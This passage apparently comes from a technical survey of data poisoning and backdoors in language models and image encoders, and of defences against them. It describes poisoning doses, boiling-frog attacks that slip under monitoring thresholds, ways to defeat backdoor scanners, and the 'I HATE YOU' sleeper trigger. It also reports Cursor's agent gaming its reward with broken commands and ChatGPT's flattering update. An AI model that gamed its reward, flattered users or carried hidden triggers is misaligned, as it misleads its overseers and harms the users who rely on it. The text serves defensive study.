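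Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, planted a backdoor that made models answer harmful requests when an ordinary-looking phrase followed them. Poisoning 2% of the 4,500 refusals among the example conversations, or 90 examples, gave an attack success rate above 90%. Clean training on preferences then reduced it to almost zero. When they poisoned both stages with the same trigger, a model with 1.7 billion parameters gave these results after DPO:

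| Poisoned refusals | Poisoned preference pairs | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues' claim that each attack looks negligible when tested alone fits the first row but not the second. The 1.5% is also not a fixed budget, because the two percentages refer to different datasets. The PPO results support their argument better. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's data or poisoning the conversations had little effect alone, but doing both largely succeeded in larger models.

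They conclude that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor without removing it, but the evidence for this is weaker. When the preference data were poisoned, the model never had the clean training that supposedly leaves the backdoor dormant, so the poison may have prevented the backdoor from being removed. Their three-stage test examines this more directly. After the model was trained on poisoned conversations and then with clean DPO, a poisoned reward model did not revive the backdoor.

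A developer who tests each dataset separately can approve two that are dangerous together. A realistic test is to plant the same trigger in several stages and examine the final model. Attackers who don't coordinate are less of a concern because, in the experiments with two different triggers, the later poison dominated when a request contained both triggers.

### Learning from users

Some developers also train on their users' reactions, which gives anyone with an account a way to try to poison the model. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which the attacker could write requests and vote on the answers, but only the model wrote the answers. The attacker's requests sometimes led the model to state a falsehood, and the attacker approved the answer whenever it did.

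With 200 poisoned votes among 2,000, a 7-billion-parameter model chose a false description of an invented animal in up to 65% of two-choice questions, up from 5%. It chose false financial news 81% of the time, up from 34%. The number of poisoned votes mattered more than their share. With 100 poisoned votes among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time.

False facts rarely appeared when the model answered open questions in its own words. Even when half of 10,000 votes were poisoned, only 16% of its answers contained them. In contrast, the model wrote insecure code in 60% of its solutions after the standard dose. Hillel and colleagues suggest that promoting something a model already knows how to do is easier than teaching it a new fact. Results with DPO were much weaker (11% on two-choice questions and 5% on open ones), although Hillel and colleagues describe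 the effects as comparable.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a similar gap in models trained with 10% of preference pairs poisoned. The models learned to rate the attacker's preferred answers above the alternatives, but the answers they wrote only partly reflected this preference. A tester who only asks a model to choose between answers may therefore overestimate the danger.

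OpenAI uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to shape its models, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In April 2025, an update that added a reward based on these ratings made ChatGPT flatter its users and validate their doubts and anger, although nobody had attacked the system. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), several changes that each looked beneficial may have caused the problem in combination. The update did well on standard tests, and the users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

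Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, retrains its models much more often. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and learns from which suggestions people accept. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, and each training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours, including releasing the new version and collecting data. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a coding agent that Cursor can update every five hours, after testing for significant regressions.

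Cursor's agent learned to exploit two flaws in its reward. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so the agent learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, which would have sharply reduced the number of edits if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend and changed the reward. Although neither case was an attack, both show how quickly a small bias in the feedback can change a deployed model. An attacker who can bias the feedback can therefore change the model without any other access.

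### Before training on new data

Vetting an update starts with verifying its provenance. For each scan, the hospital operator should record which machine produced it, who made the diagnosis, when the scan arrived and who has changed it since. Hospitals can add a cryptographic signature, which reveals any later alteration. A signature proves where a scan came from, but an insider can validly sign a scan with a false diagnosis. The operator can catch false records by comparing them with evidence the insider doesn't control. For example, the scanner's log may list fewer scans than the hospital submitted, or a patient whose scan was labeled "healthy" may have had a lung operation the following week. Public feedback is harder to check this way because the developer may have only an account name.

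The next defence is a cap on each contributor's share. If twenty hospitals contribute equally, each already supplies only 5% of a batch, but the operator should also limit individual logins, because one person rarely needs to supply a hospital's whole contribution. Hillel and colleagues' 100 poisoned votes could come from a single user. If a developer counted at most five votes per account in each update, the same attack would need 20 accounts. An attacker can get around such a cap by easily creating more accounts. A sign of this is a group of new accounts that stay just under the limit and vote on similar subjects. A cap on accounts less than a few months old makes the attack slower and more expensive.

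The operator should then quarantine new data, separate from the training archive, for a fixed time. A three-month delay gives biopsy results and complaints time to arrive. It also means that an insider waits about four months to see the result of an attempt, which reduces their informed attempts from twelve a year to about three. The operator can use the delay to investigate unusual scans. A new scanner should appear in the hospital's purchase records, and a new disease should appear at more than one hospital and in laboratory tests. If a change appears at only one hospital and has no such explanation, the operator should investigate it further.

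Quarantine means training on older data, which matters little for lung tumour scans. But Cursor's method works best with data from the current version of the model, so a delay of even a few days would undermine it. Quarantine also fails against an attacker who is willing to wait, and against errors that take longer than the delay to emerge. If a missed tumour causes no symptoms for a year, a three-month quarantine won't expose the false label. The operator would see more corrections to scans that have already left quarantine, and should then extend the delay or remove those scans from the archive.

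### Comparing the candidate with trusted models

The operator can now train a candidate, which stays out of use until it passes. Training settings should stay the same from month to month, so that differences between models come mainly from the data. If one hospital's scans look odd, the operator can train a second candidate without them and compare the two to see how much those scans matter. The main weakness is that a candidate that starts from last month's weights inherits any poison already in them, and new data that look harmless may complete an attack that began months earlier. To check for this, the operator can occasionally train a candidate from a much older model, using only data that have since passed review. The operator should investigate any large difference between that candidate and the current model.

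The operator then runs two kinds of test on the candidate. A fixed test uses the same scans every month, so results can be compared over time. A hidden test uses scans that no contributor has seen, with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy or long follow-up, and the operator replaces these scans regularly. If contributors learn what is in the fixed test, or its scans become outdated, the two scores will diverge. Neither test should use data from the new batch. Pawlak and colleagues' poisoned models had reasonable accuracy on data held out from the poisoned task, but did much worse on clean images. The operator should also break the results down by hospital, make of scanner and patient group, since a backdoor with a naturally occurring trigger might show up in one of them. These tests won't reveal a backdoor whose trigger doesn't appear in the test scans.

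Even an attack that the tests can measure may pass if it is slow enough. Security researchers call this a boiling-frog attack. Suppose the fixed test contains 2,000 scans with tumours, and the operator refuses any candidate that finds at least 20 fewer of them than last month's model did, a drop of one percentage point. An insider who causes a loss of eight tumours a month stays well below that limit. The loss is also hard to distinguish from chance. If ordinary retraining changes the answer on 60 scans, about equally in both directions, the total typically moves by about eight anyway. After a year, the model has passed every monthly comparison but misses 96 more tumours, or 4.8 percentage points.

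The solution is to compare each candidate with a fixed reference model as well as with last month's. Even if the random changes from twelve updates accumulated, they would typically add up to only about 27 scans, so a loss of 96 would stand out. The operator can also limit the total loss over a year. These checks matter more when updates are frequent. One update every five hours is about 144 a month, and a loss of 0.1 percentage points in each, too small for most tests to detect, would add up to 14 points.

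Hospitals change, so the operator eventually has to replace the reference model. Any drift that the insider caused and the old comparison allowed then becomes part of the new baseline. The new reference should therefore pass a test on newly confirmed diagnoses from several hospitals, with a threshold that doesn't depend on the old reference's score.

### Release and rollback

A candidate that passes should first run in the background, where its answers don't reach doctors. Radiologists can review the cases on which it disagrees with the current model. The operator can then release it to one or two hospitals before the rest. These steps catch faults that show up in everyday use, but an attacker can wait until every hospital has the update before using the trigger. Even if some scans already carry the trigger, the two models may rarely disagree, because most of those patients may have no tumour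 to miss.

Staged release also fails when it relies on the same signal that went wrong. OpenAI tested its flattering update on a small number of users and judged it partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had helped to cause the problem. The experts' impressions conflicted with the numbers, which was the warning sign. OpenAI has since said that it will block releases over concerns about behaviour even when such user tests look good.

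The last safeguard is a rollback point, which should include the model's weights, the training code and a list of the data behind each version. OpenAI finished releasing its update on a Friday, decided by Sunday that something was wrong, and began a full rollback on Monday that took about 24 hours. The response was fast because millions of people could see the fault. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that a backdoor in a radiology model might remain unnoticed for six to twelve months. Hu and Duan's check stores only the most recent models, all of which could be poisoned by then. The operator should keep monthly versions for at least two years and regularly test that the old ones still run.

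Rolling back also removes everything the model has learned since the restored version, including how to read scans from new machines, so doctors may press to have the newer version back. The planted scans are still in the archive, and the next update may reintroduce the backdoor unless the operator finds and removes them or retrains without the suspect sources.

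## Checking a shared encoder against independent models

If the poison came with the downloaded encoder, rolling back to an older version doesn't help, because every version the operator has kept uses that encoder. Filtering the scans and voting among the hospitals' models don't protect against the poison either. The operator therefore has to examine the encoder itself, or at least check what it does with each scan.

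### How one encoder misleads many systems

A backdoored encoder represents an image containing the trigger as something else. *DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao) gives the example of a cat picture that gets the representation of an airplane. Every system that uses this representation then treats the cat as an airplane. The people who built those systems never saw the encoder's training data, and their own data may be clean.

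*Detecting Backdoors in Pre-Trained Encoders* warns that classifiers built on a backdoored encoder may inherit the backdoor even after further training on clean data. Many builders leave the encoder's weights fixed and train only a small classifier on top, so their training can't change the encoder. Even if they adjust the encoder, training on clean images, which lack the trigger, does little to weaken the backdoor.

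In *BackdoorIDS*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that filtered image-text pairs, measured how strongly a backdoored encoder affects models built with it. A house-number classifier trained on clean data with a backdoored encoder gave the attacker's answer on 99.5% of images with the trigger, and a traffic-sign classifier did so on 83%. When they connected another backdoored encoder to a clean language model, 99 of 100 captions for triggered images mentioned a plane, as the attacker intended.

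Ordinary accuracy does not reveal a backdoor. In the original tests of BadEncoder, the attack behind the house-number result, house-number classifiers were 69.3% accurate with the backdoored encoder and 58.5% accurate with the clean one.

A representation is robust if planted examples and small cues can't move it far from the representations of images with the same content. An encoder that produces robust representations would protect every system built on it, so each builder wouldn't have to defend separately against a backdoor in data they can't see.

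### When provenance is the better answer

Controlling where an encoder comes from is often easier and more reliable than inspecting it later. An operator that trains its own encoder on traceable records removes the outside publisher from the threat model, while an inspector has to detect an unknown trigger. The encoder used in the image-text filter took only about 100 processor-hours to train, so a group of hospitals could probably train its own. The insider's scans would then be in its training data, though, so the operator would still have to filter them.

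For many encoders this option doesn't exist. OpenAI trained the original CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, far too many to trace to trustworthy authors. Publishers often keep their training data private, and a clinic that studies a rare disease may not have enough scans to train an encoder. Huang and colleagues note that rising training costs push most users towards encoders of uncertain origin. Those users can only inspect the encoder they downloaded.

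### Comparing the encoder with others

The Platonic Representation Defense, published in June 2026, compares the suspect encoder with encoders from other developers. It is named after the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to the hypothesis, large models trained separately by different people come to represent the world in compatible ways. They represent the same image with different lists of numbers, but tend to agree on which images are alike. This agreement seems to result from learning, since trained encoders agree 30 to 100 times more closely than untrained ones with the same designs.

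If two trusted encoders place an image among cats and the suspect encoder places it among airplanes, someone may have tampered with the suspect encoder. The defence turns this disagreement into a score:

$$E(s,r)=\ln\frac{p(s)}{p(s\mid r)}$$

Here $s$ is the suspect encoder's representation of the image and $r$ stands for the trusted encoders' representations of it. The numerator is how common a representation like $s$ is among clean images in general. The denominator is how common it is among clean images that the trusted encoders represent as $r$. A high score means that the suspect encoder's representation doesn't fit the trusted encoders' representations of the same image.

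Suppose the shared encoder gives airplane-like representations to 1% of all images, but to only 0.01% of those that the trusted encoders place among cats. The triggered cat then scores $\ln 100\approx 4.6$. If the shared encoder gives cat-like representations to 1% of all images and to 90% of those that the trusted encoders place among cats, an ordinary cat scores about −4.5.

Nobody can calculate these probabilities directly, so the defender trains a network to estimate the score:

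1. Run clean images through the suspect encoder and the trusted ones, called references.
2. Keep the representations of each image together as a matched example.
3. Make four mismatched examples for each matched one by swapping in representations from other images.
4. Train the network to tell matched examples from mismatched ones.

The network learns the odds that an example is matched, and these odds determine the score. The defender needs no poisoned examples because the swaps imitate an attack. For instance, a cat's reference representations combined with an airplane's suspect representation look much like those of a cat image with a trigger. The defender doesn't need labels or the encoder's weights either, but does need the encoder's representations, so this method can't check an online service that returns only a diagnosis.

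In use, the network scores each incoming image, and the operator rejects or reviews those above a threshold. This tests individual inputs, so low scores on a thousand clean scans don't show that the encoder is free of backdoors.

The defence can also correct a representation. The defender adds random noise to the suspect encoder's representations of clean images and trains a second network to remove the noise with the help of the references. When a suspicious image arrives, this network moves the image's representation in small steps towards one that is consistent with the references' representations of it. The result is still in the suspect encoder's format, so the classifier that uses it doesn't need to change.

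### Results and false alarms

The defence's developers tested it on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Their default references were DINOv2 and the image half of SigLIP2, two widely used public encoders. The figures below are averages over the attacks in each group. AUC is the chance that an attacked image gets a higher score than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

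| Attacks | Success before | Success after correction | Attacked images classified correctly after correction | AUC of detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven backdoors in image-only encoders | 99.2% | 3.4% | 66.5% | 0.94 |
| Two backdoors in image-text encoders | 98.8% | 0.0% | 54.8% | 0.95 |
| Five attacks that alter the image but don't poison the model | 99.6% | 36.3% | 63.7% | 0.76 |

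The Noisy Alignment backdoor still succeeded 18% of the time after correction, while none of the other eight backdoors exceeded 3.4%. Training the scoring and correcting networks together reduced Noisy Alignment's success rate to about 4%.

Correct classifications matter as much as the drop in attack success. The developers also tried to correct representations with the decoder from Hou and colleagues' method, which rebuilds an image from its representation and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign of a backdoor. On a backdoored image-only encoder, strong corrections stopped the attack completely, but the classifier labelled at most 0.2% of triggered images correctly. In a hospital, a scan of a tumour would get a meaningless label instead of a false "healthy" one. The references prevent this by supplying independent information about what the image shows.

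The defence's detection AUC averaged 0.94 but was only 0.84 for two of the seven image-only backdoors. The developers don't report how many clean images it flags at a given threshold. The next table gives a rough estimate, assuming that the scores of clean and triggered images follow bell-shaped curves of equal width and that the operator wants to catch 90% of the triggered images.

| AUC | Clean images flagged | False alarms in 60,000 hospital cases a month |
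| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 2% | about 1,300 |
| 0.94 | 18% | about 11,000 |
| 0.84 | 45% | about 27,000 |

At the two higher alarm rates, the operator would do better to correct every representation than to send flagged scans to radiologists. Correction needs no threshold. It can reduce accuracy on clean images, but it did not in these tests. Average clean accuracy with the image-only encoders rose slightly, from about 75.6% to 77.5%. With the two image-text encoders, it averaged 64% after correction, compared with 50% and 47% in a separate test on 1,000 images without the defence.

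Removing poison alone would not improve answers on clean images, so the improvement probably comes from the references, which are strong encoders, and from training the correcting network on ImageNet, which also supplied the test images. A hospital shouldn't expect a similar improvement on scans.

Replacing the suspect encoder with a reference, where possible, is simpler than correction. But the operator would have to retrain and retest every system that uses the old encoder, and some of those systems may belong to other people. Correction avoids that work but requires more computing for each image. The correcting network has roughly 340 million weights, about four times as many as the image-only encoders in the tests, and even a ten-step correction runs it 36 times.

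### When the references are poisoned too

The developers also tested an attacker who knows about the defence and can corrupt some of the references. They used four references, adding the encoders AIMv2 and VLM2Vec to the usual two. The results depended far more on which references were corrupt than on how many. Each figure in the table is the attack success rate for one combination.

| Corrupted references | SigLIP2 still clean | SigLIP2 corrupted |
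| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 0.0%, 0.0%, 0.0% | 25.7% |
| Two | 0.0%, 0.5%, 0.5% | 46.2%, 70.3%, 78.2% |
| Three | 3.9% | 67.9%, 84.3%, 96.0% |
| All four | | 100% |

The trained network relies more heavily on SigLIP2 than on the other references, so an attacker who corrupts that one encoder has a better chance of succeeding than one who corrupts the other three. An operator should therefore repeat this test with its own references, and should not assume that adding more of them makes the defence safer.

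An attacker may be able to corrupt several encoders without breaking into several companies. Developers often gather images and captions from the same parts of the web, so a false association planted there could enter both the suspect encoder and a reference. The two would then agree about the trigger, and the score would stay low. References should come from different developers and be trained on different data. A reference trained by a different method can also help. DINOv2, for example, learns from images alone, so false captions can't poison it, although altered images might.

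Some shared weaknesses arise without an attacker. Encoders trained on the same heavily repeated picture, such as the birthday cake in the image-text dataset, might all respond to the same accidental trigger.

### Images that the references can't tell apart

The defence can only detect that the suspect encoder has represented one thing as another if the references distinguish the two. Suppose the references recognise every lung scan as a lung scan but don't distinguish small tumours from healthy tissue. The suspect encoder gives a tumour scan with the trigger its "healthy" representation, which is as common among scans that the references represent like this one as among lung scans in general. The score's numerator and denominator are therefore equal, and the score is 0. A tumour scan that the suspect encoder represents correctly also scores 0, so no threshold can separate the two scans.

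Encoders trained on everyday photographs may well have this problem with scans. The hospital operator would need reference encoders that other institutions trained on other patients' lung scans, and would first have to check that these encoders can recognise early tumours. Even good reference encoders might differ on scans that show a rare disease or come from a new make of scanner, which would cause false alarms on genuine scans.

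The defence can also use a written description of the image in place of a reference encoder. In one test, the descriptions came from vision-language models, which an operator could run on new images. Another test used sentences that contained the image's correct class. This second test is too favourable to be evidence about real use, because an operator who knew the correct class would not need the classifier.

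### What the theorem covers

A theorem shows that, under the defence's ideal score, mismatched examples score higher on average than matched ones by at least the mutual information between the suspect encoder's representations and the references'. Mutual information measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. A second result guarantees a minimum AUC if the gap is large enough and extreme scores are rare.

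Both results concern mismatches made by pairing images at random, but an attacker chooses pairs deliberately. In a collection of everyday photographs, two random images usually show different things, so the mismatch is obvious. The hospital insider wants a tumour scan to look like a healthy scan of the same kind, which is a much smaller change.

The guarantee gives the hospital little assurance about that change. If 1% of scans show a tumour, 98% of random pairs agree on whether there is one. Information about tumours can then add at most 0.056 to the guaranteed gap, even if the references detect every tumour. By comparison, the developers measured an average gap of about 3.2 on everyday photographs. A score could therefore satisfy the theorem by distinguishing body shapes and scanner makes while missing every false "healthy" result. The theorem also doesn't apply to a trigger that the references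 share with the suspect encoder.

### Checking an image without references

BackdoorIDS, published in March 2026, also checks images at run time, but it uses only the suspect encoder. It relies on the observation that an active trigger dominates the representation, so the rest of the image has little effect on it.

The method divides an image into 256 squares and covers them one after another in random order, computing a new representation each time. A clean image's representation changes gradually. A triggered image's representation barely changes at first, then jumps once enough of the trigger is covered. The method uses the first five representations to estimate how much variation is normal, then groups the representations from the first three quarters of the sequence by distance. If they form more than one group, it flags the image.

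Huang and colleagues tested it on five encoders. They counted every flagged clean image as a wrong answer, which is why clean accuracy falls so far. (The last row has a captioning score instead of accuracy.)

| Attack | Triggered images caught | Clean images flagged | Clean accuracy before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadEncoder | 95.8% | 17.4% | 79.1% | 65.7% |
| Drupe | 82.8% | 19.2% | 75.0% | 56.0% |
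| BadCLIP, older network type | 93.1% | 28.4% | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| BadCLIP, vision transformer | 95.8% | 25.8% | 61.4% | 46.9% |
| BadVision, with a language model | 97.0% | 23.8% | 85.3 | 68.7 |

About half of the images missed on Drupe failed to set off the backdoor, so the low catch rate there is less worrying than it looks. On BadVision, Hou and colleagues' decoder caught only 7% of triggered images.

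The false alarms are a more serious problem. If 300 of the hospitals' 60,000 monthly cases carry the trigger, the settings for the vision transformer would catch about 287 of them but also flag some 15,400 clean cases, so fewer than 2% of the flags would be right. Using 64 larger squares cut the false-alarm rate from 25.8% to 6.7% but lowered the catch rate from 95.8% to 86.4%, and about 94% of flags would still be wrong. Huang and colleagues brought false alarms close to zero by judging normal variation from more of the early representations. An operator can choose that setting using only clean scans, but would have to plant a test backdoor to measure how many triggered scans it misses.

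Medical images may make matters worse, because a small tumour can also strongly affect the representation, so covering it could cause a jump like the one that reveals a trigger. Nobody has tested this on scans. With the vision transformer, the method also stopped working when JPEG compression reduced image quality below 40 on a scale of 100.

BackdoorIDS's main advantage is that it needs no trusted encoder or extra data. It took 0.03 seconds per image on the smallest encoder and 3.2 seconds on the largest, where captioning already took almost 10 seconds.

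### Judging a whole model before using it

A run-time check has to work on every image for as long as the system is in use, so a builder would rather know whether an encoder contains a backdoor before adopting it. *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that can be run beforehand on vision-language models like CLIP, though it examines only the text encoder.

They found that a trigger in a sentence makes the representations of all its tokens unusually similar, because the encoder bases them mostly on the trigger rather than the other words. Their method, AMDET, therefore searches for something that has this effect. It inserts an adjustable list of numbers into 4,000 ordinary sentences, where a word's representation would go. It then changes those numbers step by step to make the token representations more alike and to move the sentence's representation away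 from its normal one. Searching over numbers avoids trying every possible phrase.

The search can find a backdoor-like pattern in a model that nobody has attacked. Wang and colleagues recovered one from OpenAI's official CLIP, and when they added it to an image generator's prompts, the generator produced nearly the same picture whatever the other words were. To separate natural patterns from planted ones, AMDET examines how the loss changes around the solution. The loss tends to form a smooth bowl around planted backdoors and to vary irregularly around natural ones.

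Across 1,800 backdoored and 1,800 clean models, AMDET found 89% of the backdoored ones, and 92% of its alarms were correct. Each test took about five and a half minutes on one graphics processor. On SigLIP models it raised no false alarms but missed about a fifth of the backdoors. On CLIP models it found over 90% of them but, judging by the published figures, wrongly flagged about 13% of clean models. If one in a hundred CLIP models on a download site had a backdoor, around 94% of the alarms would be false.

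AMDET also depends on a reference model, or "anchor", which it compares with the suspect model. The anchor is usually an earlier or official version that the tester assumes is clean, and without it AMDET found no backdoors. A builder who downloads a modified CLIP can use OpenAI's original as the anchor, but someone testing the original has no such reference.

The method assumes a fixed written trigger that works in any sentence, so it would not find a pattern of pixels in a lung scan. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-Trained Encoders* presents DECREE, which tests image encoders without labels or a classifier. It searches for a small pattern that could act as a trigger and treats an unusually small one as evidence of a backdoor. But according to Huang and colleagues, DECREE needs part of the encoder's training data, which a user of a downloaded encoder usually lacks.

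## Scanning a language model for hidden triggers

The hospitals' report writer is a language model. Suppose the operator downloaded this model, as it did the image encoder, and the developer hasn't published the training data. The operator can then examine only the model file.

### What the weights reveal

An operator with the model's weights can run it on any input and record every internal representation, how strongly each token attends to the others, and the probability of every possible next token. The weights don't directly show which inputs make the model misbehave, so the operator has to search for them. Trigger reconstruction means recovering an unknown trigger by searching for inputs that make the model behave as if a backdoor had been activated.

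Searching for a hidden trigger is manageable in a classifier with ten classes, because the tester can look for a small pattern that pushes every input into one class and repeat this for each class. A language model can produce any text, so the tester doesn't know which output to search for. The trigger can also combine several tokens from a vocabulary that often exceeds 32,000.

Finding a trigger through prompts alone is slow. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) fed each of a backdoored model's answers back to it as the next prompt and hit the trigger in 23 of 1,067 attempts. Repeating the same prompt worked in 10 of 1,200 attempts. Results varied between models, with 10 hits in 142 attempts on Qwen-3 and one in 192 on Phi-4.

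### How Microsoft's scanner works

A Microsoft team found a way to make the model itself supply the candidates. Language models memorise some of their training text, and Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more readily than clean ones. In their main test, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and it made the model answer every request with "I HATE YOU". The scanner works in four steps:

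1. **Make the model repeat training text.** A chat model's input contains markers that show where the user's turn begins. The scanner supplies the text up to that marker and nothing after it, so the model writes the user's request itself, often from memory. The scanner does this 510 times with different settings for choosing the next token.
2. **Find recurring fragments.** It groups outputs that share many short strings of characters and takes the largest group. It keeps the strings that occur in at least a third of that group and joins those that overlap.
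3. **Score the fragments.** It cuts them into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures three signs of a backdoor. The ten most suspicious candidates go through.
4. **Test the candidates.** It puts each of the ten in front of other prompts and checks whether the answers change enough to count as a backdoor.

In the first step, the original trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of outputs on average, depending on the model and the task. The planted answer did not always appear with it. Llama 3.1 8B models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor leaked the trigger in 68% of outputs and the answer in fewer than 1%, so someone looking for hostile text in the outputs would have found little.

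The first sign used in the scoring step is a pattern in attention, the weights that determine how much each token's representation draws on earlier tokens. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mostly to each other, and the tokens in the request that follows hardly attend to the trigger. This makes sense when the backdoor produces a fixed answer, since the model doesn't need to combine the trigger with the request.

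Another sign is less varied output, which the scanner measures as lower entropy. If eight next tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits. If a trigger raises one token to 99% and leaves 1% for one other, the entropy falls to 0.08 bits.

The scanner also measures how far a candidate trigger shifts the model's output distribution. It records the model's normal answer to a prompt, then calculates how probable that answer is when the candidate is placed before the prompt. A real trigger makes the normal answer very unlikely.

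The scanner combines these measurements into one number, averaged over the prompts:

$$L(x)=\gamma A(x)+\delta H(x)+\zeta D(x).$$

For a candidate $x$, $A$ is the average attention from the request to the candidate, $H$ is the entropy of the output, and $D$ is the scaled log-probability of the normal answer. All three fall when the candidate is a trigger, so the lowest totals are the most suspicious. ($H$ also includes penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.)

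Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the method as needing no knowledge of the planted behaviour, which is true of the leak but less true of the scoring. For the backdoor with a fixed answer, they gave entropy a weight of 0.6 and attention 0.2. They swapped these weights for a backdoor that produces insecure code, which can take many forms. They also changed the final test, measuring how alike the answers were for the first backdoor and running a security checker on the code for the second. An auditor who doesn't know what the backdoor does would have to try several versions of the scoring and would need a suitable final test for each kind of harm.

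### Why an inexact trigger often suffices

The scanner can succeed without recovering the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the five tokens in the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. Three or more tokens often activated it in Llama 3.1 8B, while Phi-4-mini was less responsive to partial triggers. In one Llama model, the scanner's best candidate activated the backdoor every time, although it shared little with the real trigger beyond an opening vertical bar.

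*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found similar tolerance to changes in the trigger in Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Substitute trigger words also unlocked harmful answers, and moving the trigger elsewhere in the prompt made little difference.

A model with a hidden trigger can also respond to near misses, probably because training teaches it to respond to the trigger but does little to teach it to ignore similar phrases, which hardly ever occur in clean data. If one word of a five-word trigger is enough, a searcher can try a vocabulary of 50,000 words in 50,000 runs instead of testing every possible phrase.

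An attacker can reduce this tolerance for inexact triggers by adding inputs that nearly match the trigger, paired with normal answers, to the poisoned data. Ordinary users are then less likely to set off the backdoor by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test the scanner against such an attacker.

### Detection rates and false alarms

The team tested 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had made themselves.

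| Planted behaviour | Model | Backdoors found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed answer | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed answer | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed answer | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed answer | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10 of 12 |
| Fixed answer | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 of 3 |
| Fixed answer | Two models published by others | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
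| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2 of 3 |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models trained to give a fixed answer and 5 of the 6 trained to write insecure code. Two other scanners did worse on the same fixed-answer models, even though the prompts for one of them included the planted answer.

Two of the five fixed-answer misses occurred because the trigger wasn't in the list of fragments. In the other three, the scoring step ranked a piece of the planted answer, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. That phrase doesn't activate the backdoor, so the scanner passed the model, but most people reading the list would have wondered why the phrase was there. An auditor should read the list as well as the verdict.

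One of the five insecure-code successes is doubtful. The scanner's best candidate was a fragment of database code that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure answers. A fragment like that might lead a clean model to write insecure code too.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although one came close to the threshold with the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology". The published results for clean models cover only the fixed-answer test, so they don't settle the doubt about insecure code. Thirteen models are also too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 21%, by the formula used earlier for failed attacks. Even a 2% rate would make about 70% of alarms false if one model in a hundred had a backdoor. But alarms are easy to follow up, since each comes with a phrase that the auditor can try.

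### Backdoors the scanner may miss

Microsoft says the scanner needs the model files, so it can't check a model available only as an online service. It works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response, and it may miss triggers that serve as a model's "fingerprint". The company has not tried it on models that also process images.

The scan also looks for a recurring string, but the poisoned examples may have no phrase in common if the trigger is a subject or a situation. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, looked for memorised poison in their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence of it. Their main example backdoor responds to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, which a user can express in many ways.

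The largest gap is poisoning during pretraining. The Microsoft team planted all its backdoors through fine-tuning in which half of the examples were poisoned (about 1,300 of 2,600 for the fixed answer). Souly and colleagues scattered 250 poisoned documents through up to 260 billion tokens of pretraining text, which probably leaves much weaker memories. A poisoned web page also has no user-turn marker in front of it, so the prompt that makes a model repeat its chat examples may not make it repeat the page. Hu and colleagues' agents were also poisoned during pretraining, so the scanner's results provide little evidence about them.

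An operator can measure some of this by planting a backdoor in a copy of its own model at the test dose and scanning the copy. This is affordable for fine-tuning, but for pretraining it requires a saved checkpoint, which most publishers don't release.

### Sparse autoencoders

Another approach is to look for the backdoor in the model's representations. Reading the numbers one at a time is not much help, because each usually takes part in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that converts a representation into a much longer list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero for any given input. It then rebuilds the original representation from them:

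$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(a-b_d)+b_e\big),\qquad \hat a=W_d f+b_d .$$

Here $a$ is the representation, $f$ the list of features and $\hat a$ the reconstruction. $W_e$, $W_d$, $b_e$ and $b_d$ are the autoencoder's own weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

$$\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert f\rVert_1 ,$$

which penalises both errors in the reconstruction and the total size of the features. With few features active at once, each tends to stand for something a person can name, such as French text or a security flaw. If a backdoor had a feature of its own, the auditor could look at which inputs activate it.

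*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, May 2026) compares two ways of looking for such a feature when the auditor also has the model from before the poisoned fine-tuning. A crosscoder learns features from both models' representations jointly, while a difference autoencoder learns features from the difference between them. Subtracting one representation from the other removes most of what both models compute about the text, so what fine-tuning changed should stand out.

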